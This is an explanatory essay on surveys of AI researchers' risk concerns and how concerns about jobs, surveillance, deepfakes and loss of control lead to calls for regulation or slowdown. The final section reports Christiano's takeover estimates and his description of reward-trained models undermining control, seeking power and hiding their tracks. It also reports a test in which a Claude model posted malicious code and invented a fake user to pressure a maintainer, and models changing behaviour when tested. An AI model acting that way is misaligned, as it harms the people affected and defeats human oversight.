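About 51% of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed named hype more often (10% compared with 2%). But those who agreed also named privacy, a present-day concern, more often (5% compared with 2%).

Researchers who believed in AGI were more likely to worry about existential risk, but also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone wants a pause.

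Women named bias as a concern twice as often as men (8% versus 4%). People working in companies named jobs somewhat more often than other respondents (9% versus 7%), and were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI.

Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Everyone in the MIT study was also hopeful about some part of the field, so the signers differ less from other researchers than these figures might suggest.

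### A probability instead of a worry

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them payment, and received 2,778 responses in October 2023.

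Every participant got two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. One was about the overall value of the future and gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The other was about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The team randomly gave each participant one of three versions of this second question:

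- The plainest version had no time limit and no particular cause. The median answer was 5%.
- Another version covered only the next 100 years. The median was again 5%.
- A third asked about extinction or disempowerment through humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%.

The question about the value of the future also had a median of 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants gave a chance of at least 10%.

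The 10% estimate for extinction through loss of control is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The team randomly assigned different participants to the two versions of the question, so the groups' opinions should have been similar on average. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine, and that many participants did not have a settled number in mind.

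Wording had a far larger effect on their forecasts about work. Participants' combined forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For full automation of every *occupation*, the 50% date was about 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

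Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X." The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual wording. Grace replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that someone who really meant a tiny probability would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Her reply is a reasonable defense of the claim that participants saw a real risk, but it gives less support for using the 5% as a measurement.

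Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next 30 years, which is closer to the University College London question. Their survey is best known for its numbers on extinction, but a near-term harm worried the most participants. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI system whose goals have been set wrongly was not among the top five, though every scenario got one of those two ratings from at least a third of participants.

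### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of the 20,000 people the team invited, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about AI in this way promotes the idea that it threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that treating researchers as forecasters hides the researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

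Part of this objection is that the results will look too gloomy if people like Dietterich refuse to take part and people who fear extinction are eager to. AI Impacts has a good reply. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the later questions. Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Among participants who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%. Grace concedes that some people do stay away on principle. When the team asked people why they had declined the 2024 survey, two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

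The reply is weaker on the other part of the criticism, that the question itself may influence the answers. Grace notes that half of the participants rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that four different wordings produced similar medians. But all four wordings mention extinction, so their agreement can't show what people would have answered if the survey hadn't raised it. People who have barely thought about a subject are also the most likely to be influenced by the question. The 5% figure is good evidence that activists did not distort the sample, but not that researchers were worried about extinction before they took the survey.

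Dietterich's objection is weaker if the result is read modestly. Grace says she asks for these guesses partly because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. Thousands of researchers gave answers above zero, which is enough to refute that claim even if their numbers are rough.

She also admits that participants may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same when they asked a free-text question.

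### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and be almost certain that fabricated videos will distort elections within a few years. She would answer "5%" to Grace's team and "misinformation" to O'Donovan's. These answers are consistent because the probability she assigns to a danger doesn't show where it ranks among her worries. She may rank misinformation higher because it is more likely, because it will happen sooner, or because she can do something about it.

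A researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone may still worry more about fake videos. One could object to her priorities, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, more than any plausible toll from fake videos. But O'Donovan's team asked what worried people, not which danger had the greatest expected harm. Few people worry in proportion to expected harm, and someone who considers her own 5% a wild guess has some reason not to do so.

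Mixed views of this kind are common. In the 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all participants held both opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate survey in which Bao, Calice and Brossard classified 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists as "ambivalent," meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21.2% of the public fell into that group.

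An AI researcher could have signed the pause letter of March 2023 because she worried about misinformation, and the extinction statement that May because she saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Neither concern is unusual among AI researchers.

### What specialists in AI risk expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a narrower group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and work on the harms of AI in universities, companies, governments and civil society.

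The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Each expert rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, and gave reasons. In the next round, they saw the spread of ratings and the anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

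For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. *Catastrophic* meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic. These were the five with the highest average severity:

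| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information is on this list even though it is an ordinary near-term harm. The category excludes deliberate disinformation, which the experts rated separately. They thought misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic, at about 17%, but gave it a lower average severity because they thought it less likely to cause serious but lesser damage. False information therefore ranks above misalignment by average severity but below it by likelihood of catastrophe.

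This definition produces higher estimates than a study of extinction would. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a far stricter threshold, the death of 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of that size produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap also arises because subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do.

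The 18 risks also do not together imply that disaster is nearly certain. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the risks are connected, so a single event could count under several of them.

The experts' answers varied widely when they were asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, centralization of power 23.5%, and disinformation 22.1%. In this study too, the same people ranked risks differently when the question changed. People's overreliance on AI was eighth among these top concerns but twentieth by severity.

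### Who the surveys reached

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who completed it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 responses analyzed were 4.3%. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4% and compares it with 15% for its own 2023 survey, but the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. The AI Impacts survey still had higher rates when both surveys are measured the same way, with 15% against 7.6% for people who started and 14% against 5.3% for people who finished. This is unsurprising, since AI Impacts paid participants and O'Donovan's team did not.

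Most people invited to each survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in their sample. It is unclear which way this would skew the results, because an open-ended question about worries may attract critics of the industry as readily as people who fear extinction.

The audience at a public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter, since people who go to an event about AI and existential risk are hardly a representative sample. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organizers report asking the audience almost the same extinction question that Grace's team had used. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% and the average was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among the AI researchers. Self-selection may not account for the whole difference, because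 the Harvard version differed slightly in wording, offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and came more than two years later.

Researchers' views also differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta and others at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Since 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked at universities or research organizations, that survey could understate how common such fears are inside the leading companies, but 25 hand-picked interviews are not enough to estimate by how much.

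### Worry and support for rules

The surveys suggest that many researchers would accept stricter rules without sharing the most extreme fears. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarize it, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

O'Donovan's respondents agreed by about two to one that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Similar shares of company researchers (about 43%) and academics (47%) wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators of that material. A majority of respondents also thought industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research.

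None of that amounts to support for a pause. A survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, comes a little closer. In it, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. "Slowing or stopping" could mean anything from modest pacing to a prohibition, so the result is clearer evidence of broad unease about speed than of support for any one of the letters.

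### Answers from before the systems of 2026

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of the field, and none of the respondents had seen the AI systems of 2026 when they answered. Grace's team collected its answers in October 2023 and O'Donovan's in the summer of 2024, though its paper came out only in March 2026. Pew finished its survey no later than April 2025. The Delphi study, published in June 2026, finished its last round in November 2025.

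AI Impacts has released a newer edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It is smaller than the 2023 edition, and its answers date from 2024, so it doesn't close the gap either.

The median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5% in 2016, and it was 5% again on most versions of the question in 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in between. This is a reason not to expect newer systems to cause a sudden jump. Researchers' more specific worries may be less stable. Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in July 2026 that her group's tests show AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Respondents who wrote "malicious use" in the blank box in 2024 were mostly anticipating a future problem, but anyone giving that answer today could cite test results.

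## How worries about jobs, privacy and deepfakes lead to calls for rules

Researchers who worry about jobs, privacy or deepfakes mostly ask for rules on how people use AI and for liability when it causes damage. They rarely ask anyone to stop developing it. Some want to slow development, usually because they expect the harm to spread faster than governments, courts and employers can adapt.

### Jobs and the speed of change

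The argument about jobs applies even if AI puts people out of work only temporarily. New technology has usually created new jobs while destroying old ones, but people need time to retrain, move and find an employer.

Suppose automation eliminates 20 million jobs in a country with 100 million workers, 20 million new jobs appear, and each displaced worker needs two years to get one. If this happens over 40 years, half a million people lose their jobs each year, and about a million, or 1% of the workforce, are looking for work at any time. If it happens over five years, four million lose their jobs each year, and about eight million, or 8%, are looking. Finding a new job would probably also take longer than two years, because retraining programs would have eight times as many applicants.

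Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at Anthropic, helped organize a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in *We Must Act Now* (2026). In the announcement, he said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

The four-sentence statement came out on July 13, 2026, with more than 200 signers, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), it had nearly 2,000 signers, from Paul Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* notes that the signers include the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had been prominent AI skeptics. The signers write that AI could transform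 the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity.

Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, argued in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) that societies should make democratic choices about AI, because letting market forces play out risks "leaving most citizens behind." The market might not solve the problem by itself, because an employer who replaces junior staff with AI saves their wages but doesn't pay for their unemployment or for the shortage of experienced workers that the whole industry may face ten years later.

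The signers want institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, but as Platformer notes, they make no specific request. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped organize the statement, said better data was one of his highest priorities. Other researchers have proposed specific policies. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and help displaced workers pay to relocate. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested incentives for hiring young people, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. In a survey reported by Decrypt, 71.8% of economists supported targeted retraining, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% job guarantees.

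All these measures would help society adapt faster without slowing AI down. Korinek's argument could support either faster adaptation or slower AI development, since both would narrow the gap.

### What the job data show

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The effect measured so far is much smaller, but it falls mainly on people starting their careers.

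In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After controlling for shocks affecting whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists with it, and they remained when the team excluded technology companies.

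Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

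The two results are compatible because Brynjolfsson's team counted jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted people without any job. A graduate who would once have become a programmer but now works in a shop counts as a loss in the first study but not in the second. Irwin and Brown likewise suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

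Layoff figures are harder to interpret. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off more than a million. The count also depends on companies' explanations, and companies often have reasons to lie about why they eliminated a job.

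The data justify concern about entry-level workers but don't show a general jobs crisis. They also can't show whether Korinek is right, because he argues for preparing for a change that has mostly not happened yet.

### Training data and surveillance

Researchers raise two different privacy concerns. One is that developers train models on text, images and voices that people published for other purposes, usually without asking them. Market pressure does little to prevent this, because the people affected often aren't the developer's customers and few of them know that their data was used. The usual demand is for consent, which many respondents to the University College London survey also favored.

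The other concern is that AI may make mass surveillance practical where no law prevents it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He added that powerful AI can combine records that reveal little individually into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale." David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026) that building such profiles of millions of people used to be computationally impractical. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said the practice was not illegal and "was just never useful before the era of AI."

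Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, describes the missing protection as friction. The government already holds a lot of information about each citizen but rarely combines it, because doing so takes so much effort. Irpan would accept a less efficient government if that preserved civil liberties.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

This concern led to a public conflict in early 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and soon did so. Amodei said no American company had received that label before.

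The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided." According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight."

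The Google and OpenAI employees argued that officials were trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. In a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the tactic could succeed only as long as nobody knew "where the others stand." The Center for AI Safety had also wanted to create common knowledge with its 2023 extinction statement, and the employees used the same method to defend limits on two uses of AI.

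Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on February 27, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10. Dozens of scientists and researchers at the two companies also filed an amicus brief, a court submission by people who are not parties to the case, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. In a passage reproduced in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), they wrote that the guardrails could be established in various ways but "must be in place."

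People could support these limits for different reasons. Irpan, who signed the brief, doesn't want fully autonomous weapons to exist. Amodei thinks they may prove critical for national defense, but he also thinks today's AI is too unreliable to control them. Neither reason implies that anyone should stop training more capable models, and Amodei's might even be a reason to develop more reliable ones.

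The two companies made deals despite the letter. OpenAI announced one on February 27 and said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found large loopholes in the wording. Google signed one about two months later. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over Google's deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that it contained no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI. In August, a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally blacklisted Anthropic. The ruling helps a company that refuses such work, but it doesn't stop the government from buying the same service elsewhere.

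### Deepfakes and the companies that supply the tools

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was the lead author of *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), an open letter published on February 21, 2024. It is about AI-generated voices, images and videos that a reasonable person would mistake for real, and that are either grossly misleading or made without consent. Obvious satire is exempt. The signers ask governments for laws that would:

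- make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even if the children are fictional;
- punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them;
- require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around.

The last of these explains the title. The letter points out that the people who make deepfakes are often minors, and that requirements on them have had little effect. The company that supplies the software is easier to find and can build in safeguards, but these are only an expense to it unless it is liable for the damage. The letter compares this with malware and child pornography, where it says the law already holds the whole supply chain accountable.

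They also suggest a way to authenticate real media. A camera could attach a cryptographic seal to each photograph, and anyone could use an app to check that nobody had altered the file. This would not identify fakes, but it would give people a reason to distrust an important photograph without a seal.

The letter separates its demands from its reasons and acknowledges that signers may not share all of the reasons. These begin with sexual images and also include fraud, elections and the livelihoods of performers. The letter cites a report that pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people targeted were women. The growth figures are less dependable. The letter gives a 400% increase in sexual deepfakes from 2022 to 2023, but the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), gives the same increase for deepfakes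 of all kinds from 2019 to 2023.

The letter had more than 850 signers after two days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), and a later copy has 1,655 signatures. The signers include the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, and several people better known for warning about much larger dangers. Stuart Russell signed, as did Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement nine months earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, and he funds the company that runs the letter's website. The Center for AI Safety helped prepare or promote the letter, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that publicized it through email campaigns.

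Apart from setting a precedent for holding developers liable, the three laws would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. This suggests that these people were worried about deepfakes too, rather than using a popular issue to promote AI regulation in general.

The technology has since become easier to misuse. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, 30 seconds of recorded speech can be enough to clone a voice, and face swaps now work during live video calls. The United States had no federal law against deepfakes when the letter came out, but Congress passed one on intimate images in 2025. Scientific American has urged the country to follow Denmark, whose government proposed giving people legal rights over their own likeness.

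### Whether existing law is enough

Some critics think these problems call for enforcing existing rules rather than writing new ones. Fraud, for example, is already a crime, whether or not the criminal uses AI to imitate a voice. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that the Pentagon already had sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and that its dispute with Anthropic was mostly about "personalities and politics."

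Horowitz has a better case on weapons, where the department has had a written policy since 2012, than on surveillance. Amodei and Irpan objected to what the law permits, so they did not need to assume that officials would break it. The legal site Just Security argues that a promise not to conduct mass domestic surveillance means little while the government excludes data bought from brokers from that term. Officials could keep the promise and still compile a profile of every citizen. A department can also change its own policies, but it can't change a statute.

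But that is also a reason not to rely on companies' contracts. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that it was bad for democracy to let either the Pentagon or a company decide these rules. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), he proposed in June 2026 that the law should close the data-broker loophole.

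Deepfakes are mostly an enforcement problem. The police can prosecute a person who clones a voice to commit fraud, but cheap tools let many more people try it, some of them from abroad. Existing law is adequate for each case but may still fail when there are too many. This is a reason to regulate the suppliers of these tools, though more money for the police might also help.

### When a worry becomes a reason to slow down

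Most of these harms come from particular uses of AI, so a rule can prohibit those uses without restricting the technology. For example, a ban on cloning voices without permission doesn't require anyone to stop training large models. A pause in training wouldn't remove existing cloning tools or stop data brokers from operating.

Slowing AI development makes more sense when a harm comes from general capability and arrives before institutions can respond. Mass unemployment fits this description best. A regulator can't easily ban the harmful use of a system that does office work, because customers buy it to do that work. That is why Robert O'Callahan, the Google engineer who signed the 2023 pause letter, could give unemployment as one of his reasons for slowing down.

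Congress took about fifteen months after the deepfake letter's publication to pass a law covering part of what the signers wanted, even though hardly anyone defends fake intimate images of real people. That gives a rough idea of how slowly institutions respond. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have been far too short for Congress to pass even that law.

Extra time helps only if people use it. The government's purchases of personal data had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress before the dispute with Anthropic, but they were still legal. Congress lacked political agreement, and slower AI development would not have produced it. Slowing development is more useful when legislators are willing to act but need time to understand a new problem.

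Even people who stress how fast AI is advancing often ask governments to move faster instead. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government wrote that the gap between AI's growing capability and its governance "is becoming a crisis" and called on governments to manage AI with greater urgency.

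### Whether these harms are minor

Some near-term harms could grow into a catastrophe. The two uses that the Google and OpenAI employees opposed, for example, would be far more dangerous together than apart. People who fear extinction sometimes treat near-term harms as minor by comparison, which is often fair for single incidents.

A government that wants to crush its opponents needs many officials and informers to watch the population, and many police and soldiers to carry out orders that some of them may refuse. East Germany watched its citizens very closely, but its government still fell after security forces let the mass protests of 1989 go ahead. AI that profiles everyone could replace most of the watchers. Reliable autonomous weapons could replace many of the soldiers and the human judgment that Amodei says such weapons can't be trusted to exercise. A ruler with both could identify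 the organizers of a protest before it began, and would have much less reason to fear a mutiny.

If this happened in many countries, it could amount to the global collapse of democracy that specialists in Saeri's Delphi study counted as catastrophic. It is less clearly an existential risk, since a few people would still be in control and might eventually lose power. The scenario also depends on weapons that do not yet work reliably, and on courts, legislatures and voters failing to intervene in time.

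Most near-term harms have no comparable path to catastrophe. A fake kidnapping call can devastate a family, but even a very large number of such calls would not give anyone lasting power over a country. A pause is also not always the right response to a potentially catastrophic harm. The employees could name the two uses they feared, so they asked their companies to refuse those uses.

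## How fear of catastrophe leads to a call to slow down

Researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI altogether have no short list of uses to refuse, because the danger would come from what a system can do, whoever owns it and whatever the customer wanted. A rule against particular uses would offer little protection, so these researchers want to change the pace of development itself. Their argument usually has five premises and a conclusion:

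1. AI capabilities are rising fast and may soon exceed people's.
2. Developers cannot reliably understand or control the systems they build.
3. Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Some failures would be permanent.
5. People would use extra time to reduce the danger.
6. Therefore developers should slow down together.

Few people reject all five premises, but rejecting one may be enough to avoid the conclusion. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident that all five are true. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that a 33% chance is enough to justify one when human survival is at stake.

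### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

For most of their careers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought human-level AI was far away. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," Hinton said, as quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. He left Google in the spring of 2023 and explained that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

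One of Hinton's reasons was that digital minds can share what they learn. Many copies of a model can learn separately and pool the results at once. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them has learned, in remarks that Fortune (2023) also reported. Bengio later made the same point and noted that human speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-center link could transfer it in under a minute.

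Hinton also named near-term harms. He expected deepfakes to leave people unable to tell what was real, thought AI could eliminate jobs, and saw no easy way to keep "bad actors" from using it. He had not signed the pause letter, and he said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that it was "far too late" to stop AI, but in October 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Bengio had known the arguments for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of AI that is more capable than people. He understood the reasoning but thought the danger was decades or centuries away, and he continued to feel good about his work.

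When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. He was already working on a way to give such models the deliberate reasoning they lacked. He reasoned that if they were this close to human level without it, human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had assumed. He changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

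He then read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable." He also wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and the catastrophes he now considered possible, saying "some days, I wish I could just brush them away."

Bengio's emphasis had changed within months. When he signed the pause letter, he was mostly worried about what malicious or careless people might do with AI, and he listed discrimination and lethal drones among its existing harms. He also wrote that people should weigh every risk by its size and probability, and that distant risks were more uncertain. That same rule could lead him to a different conclusion once he thought human-level AI might be five years away.

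Bengio warns that his own thinking may be biased too. But his account is more credible because he had built his career on the belief that his work did good, which gave him a strong motive not to reach this conclusion.

### The Hinton Lectures of 2026

In November 2026, Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'*, an article by Shivaune Field (2026) for Forbes Australia, reports that he told the audience he and his peers had always assumed neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. By then, Bengio had even urged safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies.

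The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months earlier. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots," and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

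Christiano gave several probabilities that week and the next, and they answer different questions:

- He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers moved as fast as they could.
- He put the chance of a takeover within one year at nearer 10% than 1%, in an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
- He gave "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome, that misaligned AI would within a year stop people from living normally. This includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

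He is using these round numbers to express how worried he is, and the difference between 10% and 20% means little. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

### Who accepts which step

Evidence of rising capabilities has moved the most people. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He saw roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that recent events had made him expect enormous changes sooner, possibly within months.

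Others expect a slower pace. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves AI, at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan, so their disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem.

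Christiano's main concern about *control* is how developers train models. In a September 2026 statement, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) reported in Chinese, he explained that training teaches models to get as much reward as possible. In theory, this could lead an AI agent to undermine human control, seek power and hide its tracks in pursuit of goals that are merely correlated with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this is no longer only theoretical. In Toronto, he gave the example of a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude model posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub and invented a fake user to pressure the project's maintainer.

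The incident shows that a model pursuing an assigned task can treat a person as an obstacle, but one incident can't show how often models behave this way or whether they could ever take over anything. Good behavior in tests is also weak evidence of safety because, as Christiano told his audience, models can notice when someone is testing them and change their behavior.

The premise about *competition* has wide support, and not only from people who want a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* relies on it. Bengio wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's release gave less cautious companies an advantage, and he suspected that many people in the industry hoped for rules that would bind everyone. Hinton consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano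 said in Toronto that the same attitude causes a "race to the bottom."
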